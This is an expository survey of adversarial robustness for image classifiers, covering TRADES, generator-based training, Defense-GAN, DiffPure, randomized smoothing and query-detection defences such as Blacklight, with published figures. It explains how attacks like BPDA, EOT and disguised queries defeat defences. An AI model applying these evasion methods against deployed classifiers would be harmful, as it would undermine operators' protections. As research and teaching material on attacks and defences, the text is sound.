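A classifier's accuracy on unaltered inputs can conflict with its resistance to attack. Zhang and colleagues give the example of points on a line from 0 to 1, where the true class alternates between two values every ε. A classifier that follows this pattern is always right on unaltered points, but an attacker can always fool it because every point is within ε of the other class. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is right half the time, and no attack changes its answer. The example proves that a trade-off can exist, but not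 that one is unavoidable for photographs. People label photographs accurately, and changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 rarely changes their labels.

Their training method, TRADES, gives each part of the error its own term:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(f(x), f(x'))\right]$$

The first term rewards the right label on the original image. The second penalises any difference between the predictions for the original and the perturbed image. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes this difference as a KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, even if the classifier gives the correct label, "cat", a probability of only 0.5 on both images. The method of Mądry and colleagues would still train the classifier to raise that probability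 on the perturbed image.

The attack has no gradient to follow at the original image, where the two predictions match, so TRADES adds a little random noise before running PGD. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The table shows its effect on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Weight on the second term | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
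|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increases accuracy under attack by 18 points and lowers accuracy without an attack by about 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds 6 more points under attack and lowers accuracy without an attack by another 5. On a larger network, a weight of 6 gave 84.92% accuracy without an attack and 56.61% under PGD. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.30% and 47.04%. A weight of 1 gave 88.64% and 49.14%, both higher than their network's results.

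### Why defenders rarely train on evolved images

The one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 used up to 400 candidates for 100 generations, or 40,000 queries per image. Attacking all 50,000 training images this way would take up to 2 billion forward passes per epoch. Ten-step PGD needs 500,000 gradient steps, each a forward and a backward pass, and a trained generator needs 50,000 forward passes. GenAttack needs far fewer queries than the one-pixel attack, but at its median of 804 per image, an epoch would still take about 40 million. The defender also can't reuse the images for long, because the network's weak points change as its weights do.

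A defender who is training a network already has its gradients, so they gain little from evolutionary search, which doesn't use them. Evolved images are more useful for training against errors that gradient attacks aren't designed to find, as when Nguyen and colleagues retrained classifiers on fooling images.

Even PGD takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues say adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training, though they also cite faster algorithms that add almost no running time.

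### Putting a generator in the loop

A generator could replace the PGD steps with a single forward pass, and its design can automatically keep the perturbation within the budget ε. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) describes a generator whose last layer is a tanh function. The output of tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the perturbation can't exceed ε after scaling.

Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, alternated between training a generator and a classifier. The generator turns the gradient of the loss for each photograph into a perturbation, and the classifier learns from both the original and the altered picture. Each perturbation therefore requires one gradient calculation and one generator pass. Their main result is a lower error rate on the CIFAR test images than with Dropout and other methods of preventing overfitting. This is a gain in ordinary accuracy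 and doesn't show how well the classifier would resist PGD.

*GanDef* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2019) trains a classifier on adversarial images alongside a competing discriminator, which influences the features the classifier uses. Against white-box attacks, this classifier was about as accurate as the best adversarially trained ones. A variant, GanDef-Comb, had the highest overall accuracy when more than 41.7% of the inputs were adversarial.

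When one classifier is more accurate on ordinary images and another is more accurate under attack, the better choice depends on the share of inputs that are adversarial. As an invented example, suppose the first scores 90% without an attack and 40% with one, and the second scores 85% and 47%. If a share $r$ of the inputs is adversarial, their overall accuracies are $0.90 - 0.50r$ and $0.85 - 0.38r$, which are equal when $r$ is 41.7%. Below that share the first classifier is more accurate overall, so a service that receives one adversarial image in a thousand would do better with it.

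None of this shows that a generator can replace PGD in training. A generator may produce only a few patterns, as Baluja and Fischer's networks did when they returned nearly the same perturbation for every photograph. The classifier could then learn to resist those patterns and little else, as it did with FGSM.

### Extra training images

Defenders have had more success using generative models to supply extra training images and PGD to make the attacks. Liu and Hsieh (2018), in *Rob-GAN*, observed that adversarially trained networks resist attacks much better on their training images than on new ones. As training went on, the loss gradient stayed small around the training images but kept growing around the test images. The network's output had become stable near the training images, and adding more images would cover more of the space between them.

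Their loss adds generated images to the real ones, with PGD attacking both:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{generator}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Rob-GAN trains the generator and the classifier together. The classifier is part of the discriminator, which predicts both whether a picture is real and which class it belongs to. PGD perturbs the real photographs before they reach the discriminator. A fine-tuning stage then trains only the classifier, using the loss above.

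On CIFAR-10, the extra images raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under a strong PGD attack from 29.6% to 36.4%. On 143 ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels, accuracy rose from 20.05% to 32.4% without an attack and from 8.32% to 13.7% at the largest attack budget, 0.03. Liu and Hsieh scaled pixel values from −1 to 1, so that budget is only about 4/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale. They tested with PGD alone and wrote that they expected other gradient attacks to give the same results.

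A generator can help even when it learned from the same photographs as the classifier, because it can produce cats that fall between those in the training set. The gain depends on the generator's quality. If it is asked for a cat and produces a picture that looks like a dog, that picture teaches the classifier a wrong label. One remedy is to have an ordinary classifier label the pictures, since it is more accurate on unperturbed ones. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* combines TRADES with this kind of labelling for extra unlabelled images. TRADES suits such images because its second term doesn't use the label.

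Diffusion models later replaced GANs as the source of generated training images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues reported that images from better diffusion models make the trained networks more robust. Some of the strongest networks on public leaderboards use their approach or a similar one.

### AutoAttack

Zhang and colleagues tested their TRADES network with several attacks at the same perturbation budget, and its accuracy ranged from 56.43% under 1,000 steps of PGD to 81.58% under an L-BFGS attack. Defenders who chose their own attack could therefore overstate a network's robustness, deliberately or not. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) raises the same concern about TRADES itself.

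Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, from 2020, is now the usual test. It runs four attacks, which Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) list in *NERO-Net*:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss. APGD is a form of PGD that shortens its own steps as it goes and carries momentum from one step to the next.
- APGD aimed at particular wrong classes, using a loss built from differences between the classifier's raw scores. This loss still gives a usable gradient when the classifier is so confident that cross-entropy is nearly flat.
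- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class.
- Square Attack, the random search that needs no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. If one attack fools the classifier on 40 images out of 100, another fools it on 35, and at least one attack succeeds on 48, the robust accuracy is 52%. The attacks have no settings for the defender to tune, so results are comparable. On adversarially trained networks, the last two attacks often add little. Valentim and colleagues found that these two lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

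### Where robust accuracy stands

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the accuracy of the leaderboard's 186 models on unaltered images with that of ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model in each category, then the average number of points by which robust models trail ordinary ones. The last column covers only the 90 models for which Bunzel found an ordinary version with exactly the same architecture.

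| Test | Robust accuracy, best model | Its accuracy without attack | Average gap to the best ordinary model | Average gap to the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 12.01 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 7.71 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 29.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

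On CIFAR-10, the best model on the leaderboard misclassifies 6.4% of photographs without an attack, and AutoAttack fools it on another 18.3%. Its accuracy under attack is therefore 75.3%, a large improvement on the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported under a weaker test in 2017. But it still gets about one image in four wrong when the attack is limited to changes most people would hardly notice. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so results published elsewhere since then may be better.

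Comparing adversarially trained models with the best ordinary model overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary models have different architectures and some were trained on very large extra image collections. Comparing models with the same architecture is fairer, but it could understate the loss, because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models were trained on additional data, while the ordinary baselines mostly come from the papers that introduced each architecture.

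Bunzel also reports averages that include 94 models matched to a similar architecture instead of the same one. The CIFAR-100 average, 17.47 points, is probably too high. The best CIFAR-100 model is listed as 20.21 points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart, which would put the counterpart at 95.34%. Bunzel uses the same figure for a similar network on CIFAR-10, whereas an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100. Some figure captions in *VanillaBench* also contradict its tables. According to one, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% accuracy on unaltered images, but the average in the tables is 87.49%.

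Adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images less than it used to. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models trail the best ordinary model by 5.85 percentage points on average, about half the gap for all 98 models. The ten most robust models still trail by 21.21 points on CIFAR-100 and 13.06 on ImageNet.

### Evolving a sturdier network

Evolution can also work for the defender. Dong and colleagues sort evolutionary defences by what they improve: the training data, the design of the model, the training strategy, or the safeguards around a deployed system. Valentim and colleagues evolved the design. Each generation of NERO-Net has one parent network and four children, which differ in their layers, connections and training settings. The search trains each child for 10 to 30 minutes on ordinary images and scores it by

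$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C \times A}{C + \beta^2 A}$$

where $C$ is the share of images labelled correctly, $A$ is the share of those that stay correct under FGSM, and $\beta$ is 4. This value of $\beta$ favours ordinary accuracy. The best network had $C = 0.875$ and $A = 0.333$, for a fitness of 0.798. Adding 0.10 to $C$ would raise the fitness by 0.077, while adding 0.10 to $A$ would raise it by only 0.027.

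Because $A$ excludes images that the network misclassifies to begin with, a network that gives almost every image the same label could score well. The search therefore penalises any network that gives one label to more than 90% of images.

Valentim and colleagues used FGSM because a stronger attack would reduce every candidate's accuracy to near zero, leaving too little difference between candidates to select the better ones. They didn't use adversarial training during the search, so that any resistance would come from the network's design. The table compares the winning network with NSGA-Net, the earlier evolved network from which the search started. The accuracies under attack cover only images that the network labelled correctly before the attack.

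| Training | Test | NERO-Net | NSGA-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No attack | 93.47% | 95.55% |
| Ordinary | FGSM, 8/255 | 47.88% | 39.73% |
| Ordinary | PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | 0.13% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | No attack | 84.08% | 84.89% |
| Adversarial | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 40.40% | 47.13% |
| Adversarial | Two parts of AutoAttack, L2 0.5 | 70.98% | 60.79% |

The search found a design that resists the attack used to select it, but PGD removed almost all of that resistance. After adversarial training, NERO-Net did worse than NSGA-Net, the network it evolved from. Over all test images, NERO-Net's accuracy under AutoAttack was 33.96%, against about 40% for NSGA-Net. The paper's abstract gives NERO-Net's overall accuracy as 40%, but that figure excludes images it misclassified without an attack. Valentim and colleagues suggest that NERO-Net, with 26.72 million parameters to NSGA-Net's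 3.37 million, needs a different training recipe, which they haven't tested.

### Outside the training budget

NERO-Net did better than NSGA-Net under the L2 attack, which neither network was trained against. The L2 figures in the table come to about 60% accuracy over all test images for NERO-Net and 52% for NSGA-Net. So L-infinity training gives some protection against L2 changes, but both networks fall well short of the 87.28% that the best RobustBench model reaches at the same L2 budget.

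Robustness in one norm guarantees little in another, as a linear classifier shows. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε can lower the true class's lead by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Suppose that sum is 3 for two classifiers, one with its weight spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and the other with its weight on the three values of a single pixel. At 8/255, an attacker can lower either lead by 0.094, so L-infinity training does not favour either classifier. But changing one pixel by the full range lowers the first lead by at most 0.003 and the second by up to 3.

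Adversarial training protects real networks more than this example guarantees. In tests by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, it roughly halved the share of pictures whose predicted label a one-pixel change could alter, and TRADES reduced that share further. The training objective doesn't cover such changes, because turning a black pixel white changes it by about 32 times the L-infinity budget.

Larger changes of the same kind can also fool an adversarially trained network. Mądry and colleagues found that accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply just beyond the training budget of 0.3. The same network seemed to resist L2 changes so large that the digits could confuse even people. A network is unlikely to read digits better than people do, so PGD may have failed to find the most damaging L2 changes.

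Unrestricted images are the hardest case, because adversarial training protects the area around each training image, and a newly generated image need not be near any of them. Song and colleagues' latent search fooled adversarially trained classifiers in most attempts. Training on generated images might close part of this gap by extending protection to the kinds of images the attacker's generator produces. Rob-GAN was tested only on small perturbations of existing photographs, so its results don't settle the question.

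## How do image cleaning, hidden gradients and proven bounds fare as defences?

A defender can clean each image before classifying it, rather than change the classifier as adversarial training does. Cleaning works with any classifier and doesn't commit the defender to one norm. But it is hard to test, and several cleaning methods looked strong only because the attacks used to test them were not working properly.

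### Replacing the image with a generated one

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, trained a GAN on unaltered images and used its generator $G$ as a filter. For each input $x$, the defence looks for the latent vector whose generated image is nearest:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

The classifier then receives $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. The generator learned only from unaltered pictures, so it should be able to reproduce a digit but not the perturbation added to it.

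Suppose images have just two values, and a generator can only make images whose two values are equal. An attacker changes (0.7, 0.7) to (0.9, 0.5). Cleaning replaces the attacked image with the nearest one the generator can make, which is (0.7, 0.7), so it removes the whole perturbation.

No formula gives $z^*$ for a real generator, so Defense-GAN runs gradient descent from several random starts and keeps the best match. With 100 steps, going from one start to 20 raised accuracy from 70.4% to 99.7% on unaltered MNIST digits and from 53.3% to 94.6% on digits altered by FGSM. Adding more steps eventually lowers accuracy on altered digits, which was 93.3% after 400 steps and 90.8% after 1,600, because a very close match also copies some of the perturbation.

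Samangouei and colleagues ran three white-box attacks on four MNIST networks, using 200 steps and 10 starts. The defended networks kept 91.6% to 98.9% accuracy, while the undefended ones fell to between 1.7% and 33.1%.

### Why the white-box attacks failed

A white-box attacker of Defense-GAN has to pass the gradient through all 200 steps of its search. Each step multiplies the gradient by a factor, so it can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large. Samangouei and colleagues counted this as a strength, and noted that increasing the number of steps from 25 to 200 raised one network's accuracy under FGSM from 94.7% to 98.8%.

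Their own results, though, show that the white-box FGSM attack missed errors. FGSM images made on a separate network and transferred to the four defended ones left accuracy between 88.4% and 93.6%, whereas FGSM images made with full access, at the same budget of 0.3, left it between 95.6% and 98.9%. An attacker with full access can also use the transferred images, so a white-box attack should do at least as much damage as they do.

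Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked Defense-GAN in two ways. The first attack searches the latent vectors directly:

$$\min_z \; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z))$$

Here $\ell$ is low when the classifier makes a mistake, and $c$ sets its weight. In the two-value example, this attack might change (0.7, 0.7) to (0.4, 0.4). The generator can make that image exactly, so perfect cleaning would return it unchanged. The gradient passes through the generator only once and doesn't vanish. The attack succeeded on every digit, with changes only 1.46 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended classifier. The generator's own output therefore contains adversarial images close to real digits, and the idea behind the defence gives almost no protection. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) notes that unrestricted images may also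 defeat Defense-GAN, because they contain no explicit perturbation to remove.

The first attack fails against Defense-GAN as built, because the imperfect search returns a slightly different image from the one the attacker submitted. In the second attack, Athalye and colleagues ran the search as usual but computed the gradient as if the search had returned its input unchanged. This cut accuracy to 55%, using perturbations with an L2 size of up to about 4, or an average of roughly 0.14 per pixel. The remaining protection seems to come from flaws in the search, which a defender can hardly rely on.

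### Other defences with the same fault

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018, all of which claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven of them relied on gradient masking. The gradients failed for three reasons, each with its own remedy:

- **The defence includes a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding.** The attacker uses the real step when computing the classifier's answer and a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. This is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the method behind the second attack on Defense-GAN.
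- **The defence makes random choices.** The gradient from one run is then misleading, so the attacker averages it over many runs. This is called expectation over transformation (EOT).
- **The defence runs a long loop.** The attacker looks for a way around the loop, as in the latent search, or uses BPDA.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.2, so a pixel at 0.47 becomes 0.4. Raising the pixel to 0.48 still gives 0.4, so the true gradient is zero. BPDA instead takes the classifier's gradient at 0.4 and applies it to the original pixel. If that gradient points towards a higher value, the attack keeps raising the pixel, and within a budget of 8/255 it reaches 0.501, which rounds to 0.6.

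The table shows how four of the defences and ordinary adversarial training fared. The claimed figures come from the inventors' own tests.

| Defence | Data | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each value into a row of ones and zeros) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (cleans the image with a generative model) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
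| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 91.6% to 98.9% | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

Athalye and colleagues fully defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated Defense-GAN, but could not refute the claims for adversarial training with PGD. Thermometer encoding was also combined with adversarial training, with a reported accuracy of 80%. BPDA cut that to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves alone. The 80% figure was already suspect, because images transferred from another network had cut accuracy to 67%.

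### Checking for hidden errors

Gradient-free attacks such as GenAttack can expose the same fault. When one succeeds and a gradient attack with the same budget fails, the defence has hidden the errors from the gradient without removing them. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) calls this a strong indication of masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues list four more signs:

- One step of a gradient attack does better than many steps.
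- Random sampling finds adversarial images where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.

AutoAttack combines gradient-based attacks with the gradient-free Square Attack, which can still reduce the accuracy of a defence that only masks gradients. Its scoring also follows Athalye and colleagues' advice to take the best attack for each image.

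Passing these checks doesn't prove that a defence works. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. But some defences, particularly those that use randomness, mask gradients without showing these signs. A gradient-free attack can also fail because it needs more queries than the tester allows.

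Athalye and colleagues therefore call for an adaptive attack, which the tester designs after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how it works. If the defender changes the defence, the tester has to design a new attack. Athalye and colleagues also object to limiting the attacker's computation, because a defence that only increases the time needed to make each adversarial image from one second to ten does not make the model more robust.

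### Cleaning with a diffusion model

Diffusion models produce better pictures than GANs, so they seemed likely to clean images better too. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which has two steps. It first adds random noise to the input $x_a$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ falls as the chosen amount of noise, $t^*$, rises. A diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and the classifier labels the result.

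With $\alpha = 0.9$, for example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, where a budget of 8/255 becomes 0.063, so the noise is about five times as large as the perturbation. The model should then rebuild the picture from its broad shapes, with little trace of the perturbation, but too much noise also destroys the object. Nie and colleagues proved that the overall distributions of clean and adversarial images move closer together as the noise grows. This does not guarantee that any particular image will regain its correct label.

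Against AutoAttack, with gradients averaged over 20 runs, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, with a ResNet-50, it kept 40.93%, compared with 37.89%.

DiffPure also did well against other kinds of changes. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained under an L-infinity budget kept 49.0% accuracy within that budget but only 19.2% under L2 changes of size 1. DiffPure scored 70.0% and 70.9% respectively. It isn't trained against any attack, so its training doesn't favour one norm.

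When Nie and colleagues removed the noise by a method with no random steps, accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They suggested that randomness makes the defence more robust. In hindsight, randomness could also have raised the accuracy by making the attack's gradients worse.

### What stronger tests found

To compute the gradient through DiffPure, an attacker must work backwards through every noise-removing step, and storing all those steps takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation to recover the gradient without storing the steps. *NADD* (2026), citing earlier work, warns that this method can overstate robust accuracy. *DiffAttack* (2023), unrelated to the transfer attack of the same name, attributes the failure of earlier attacks on diffusion cleaning to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness.

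BPDA doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes that cleaning barely changes the image. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this is roughly true of blurring and JPEG compression, but diffusion models substantially alter even unperturbed images. Nie and colleagues' own results are consistent with this, since BPDA was the weaker attack on DiffPure, which kept 81.40% accuracy under BPDA and 70.64% under AutoAttack.

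Later evaluations used PGD with exact gradients, averaged over many runs. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports two re-estimates of the 70.64% figure, 46.84% and 45.83%. Both are close to the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues' network kept under PGD in 2017, and far below the 75.28% achieved by the best adversarially trained model on RobustBench.

*Keep It Real* (2025) shows how easily a weak attack can mislead someone testing a defence. One attack left a diffusion-cleaned classifier at 69% accuracy, about the same as random noise did, so its gradients gave no useful information. A second attack reduced average accuracy to 28.1%, but took two days on two high-end graphics processors. Few researchers will use that much computing time to test their own defence.

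Testing has become more demanding. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses 200 steps of PGD with exact gradients and 20 noise samples per step, or 4,000 passes through the cleaning process for each image. It cites evidence that this kind of attack reveals more errors in diffusion defences than AutoAttack does. Even long attacks may stop too soon. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested cleaning on web pages shown to AI agents. On a sample of 20 pages, continuing the attack to 180 steps lowered one method's accuracy by a further 15 points and another's by 2.5.

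Newer methods do somewhat better than DiffPure. *FlowPure* (2025) reports higher robust accuracy than DiffPure at a range of noise levels, but its accuracy also drops sharply once the attacker knows about the cleaning. *TARO* (2026) tested a version of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with an attack called DiffBreak, which makes smooth, broad changes that a denoiser tends to leave in place, and accuracy fell to 0.0%. These changes differ in kind from PGD's, so this result doesn't replace the estimates of about 46%. In the same test, a newer cleaning method kept 85.41% accuracy and TARO's own method kept more. Both results come from only 64 images and deserve little weight until outsiders have designed attacks for these methods.

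Cleaning can also fail against an attacker who knows nothing about it. In their February 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues made adversarial images using an ordinary ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and tested them on a classifier protected by DiffPure. The ten-step I-FGSM attack succeeded on 8.7% of images, but GRA, a gradient attack designed to transfer between models, succeeded on 41.3%.

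### A vote with a proven radius

The defences above can only report that known attacks failed. Randomized smoothing comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier $f$ and build a new one, $g$, which returns the label that $f$ gives most often to noisy copies of the image:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

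If the top label has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has $p_B$, then no perturbation with an L2 size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the answer of $g$. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is 0 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from a sample. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, and 80,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph get the label "cat". Allowing for sampling error, we can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.796, which leaves at most 0.204 for all the other labels together. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.796)$ is 0.83 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.204)$ is −0.83, the radius is 0.25 × 1.66, or about 0.41.

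In the proof, the worst classifier that could have produced these votes is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. Moving the image by a distance $d$ lowers this classifier's "cat" vote to $\Phi(0.83 - d/\sigma)$. The actual vote is therefore at least 59% at a distance of 0.3. The guaranteed minimum falls to 50% at 0.41 and to 43% at 0.5, where "cat" might lose.

The guarantee assumes nothing about $f$ or how the attacker found the perturbation, so it holds against PGD, genetic algorithms, trained generators and future attacks. Masked gradients don't affect it, because the proof uses only the votes. A radius above 1.73 rules out every one-pixel attack, since changing one colour pixel alters the image by at most that much in L2 distance.

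The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a proven radius at least as large as the one shown.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A larger $\sigma$ allows larger radii but makes the noisy copies harder to label. The number of samples also limits the radius, which is only about $3.8\sigma$ even when all 100,000 copies get the same label. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, while labelling it from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. With only 100 copies the classifier sometimes gives no label, and an attacker can make this happen more often by changing the image by slightly less than the radius.

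The base classifier must classify very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Later work instead puts a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier to remove the noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) does this with a classifier that scores 88.6% on unaltered ImageNet pictures. This arrangement resembles DiffPure with a vote added, and the proof still applies because the two networks together count as $f$. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) finds that the diffusion model misestimates the noise, so the classifier receives slightly odd pictures. It reports higher certified accuracy after training the classifier to handle them.

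### Outside the radius

The proven radii are small compared with the budgets that most attackers use. On a 224 × 224 picture, an L-infinity budget of 4/255 allows an L2 change of up to 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. At 16/255 the limit is 24.3. GRA could therefore fool a smoothed classifier on 43.1% of images in the February 2026 benchmark without contradicting the proven bounds. I-FGSM fooled it on 26.2%, which is probably little more than the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

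The votes don't guarantee the answer outside the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any larger perturbation, some classifier with the same votes would give a different answer. The actual classifier may still give the same answer for much larger perturbations. Gaussian noise certifies only a round region, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify other shapes with other kinds of noise.

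A certificate also guarantees that the classifier gives the same answer for all nearby pictures, but that answer may be wrong. If an attacker generates a new picture of a 3 that the smoothed classifier labels "8", the classifier can certify the label "8" for every picture nearby.

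## Can a service stop an attack that works by repeated queries?

An evolutionary attack on a photograph sends the classifier hundreds or thousands of nearly identical pictures. Few honest users do this, so the operator of an online classifier can watch for the pattern and block the sender. The operator can also make each answer less useful to the attacker. Neither measure requires retraining the classifier, but both depend on the attacker needing to query it repeatedly.

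### Keeping a record of past queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed that a service should remember what each user has submitted. For every new image, their detector does the following:

1. It runs the image through an encoder, which returns a list of 256 numbers. The training teaches the encoder to give a picture and its shifted, rotated or brightened copies similar lists.
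2. It finds the 50 most similar lists among the user's earlier images.
3. If the average distance to those 50 is below a threshold, it raises an alarm, and the service cancels the account and clears the history.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would raise an alarm if submitted in random order. An honest customer would then lose an account about once every 1,000 images, and the researchers acknowledge that a real service may need a lower false-alarm rate.

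Chen and colleagues tested the detector on two label-only attacks that made no attempt to avoid it. The Boundary Attack took an average of 14,720 queries per image and set off 288 alarms, and NES took 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both set off one alarm per 51 queries, the fastest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier images. Both attacks still succeeded on every image, so the defence relies on the cost of opening a new account after each alarm. When the researchers disguised the queries to look less alike, their best version succeeded 76% of the time and needed 97 accounts per image.

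An attacker with a single account would have to wait after each alarm for old queries to expire. If the service keeps each query for 100 hours, an attack that sets off 97 alarms would be delayed by more than a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries instead, Chen and colleagues estimate that flushing them out after every alarm would cost about $1,500 in total at Google's prices, compared with $20 for an attack on a service without a detector.

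A simple limit on queries does much less. Google then allowed each user 1,800 queries per minute, so the Boundary Attack could finish in about eight minutes. With a cap of 100 queries a day, the same attack would take 147 days from one account, but the cap would also block customers with thousands of photographs to label.

### Blacklight

Banning accounts doesn't help much against someone who has plenty of them. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, therefore compare each query with those of all users. Comparing one ImageNet picture with a million others value by value took them 23 minutes, so Blacklight stores a short fingerprint of each picture:

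1. Round every pixel value to a coarse scale with steps of 50 (out of 255), so that most small changes disappear.
2. Write the values in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs.
3. Convert each run into a number with a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input but can't be run backwards. A secret value mixed into the hash stops outsiders from computing it themselves.
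4. Keep the 50 largest numbers as the fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any stored picture, reject the query.

The one-pixel attack shows why this works. Any two of its candidates differ in at most two pixels. If a pixel's three colour values sit side by side in the row, each altered pixel affects 22 runs, so at least 3,009 of the 3,053 runs are identical. The two fingerprints should therefore share 49 or 50 of their 50 numbers.

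Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks, including both forms of NES, on four kinds of classifier. It detected every attack. On ImageNet, it raised the first alarm after an average of two to seven queries for four of the attacks and 48 for the Boundary Attack, and it flagged at least 94.9% of each attack's queries. When it rejected the flagged queries, no attack finished within 100,000 queries. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images raised an alarm.

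When Li and colleagues tested Chen and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10, it flagged at most 1.8% of the attack queries, and attackers who carried on from new accounts succeeded 78% to 100% of the time. The share is low because the detector clears its history after each alarm, so it can't flag more than one query in 51. Li and colleagues assumed that attackers can get accounts cheaply, while Chen and colleagues had assumed that each one costs something.

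### Adaptive tests and false alarms

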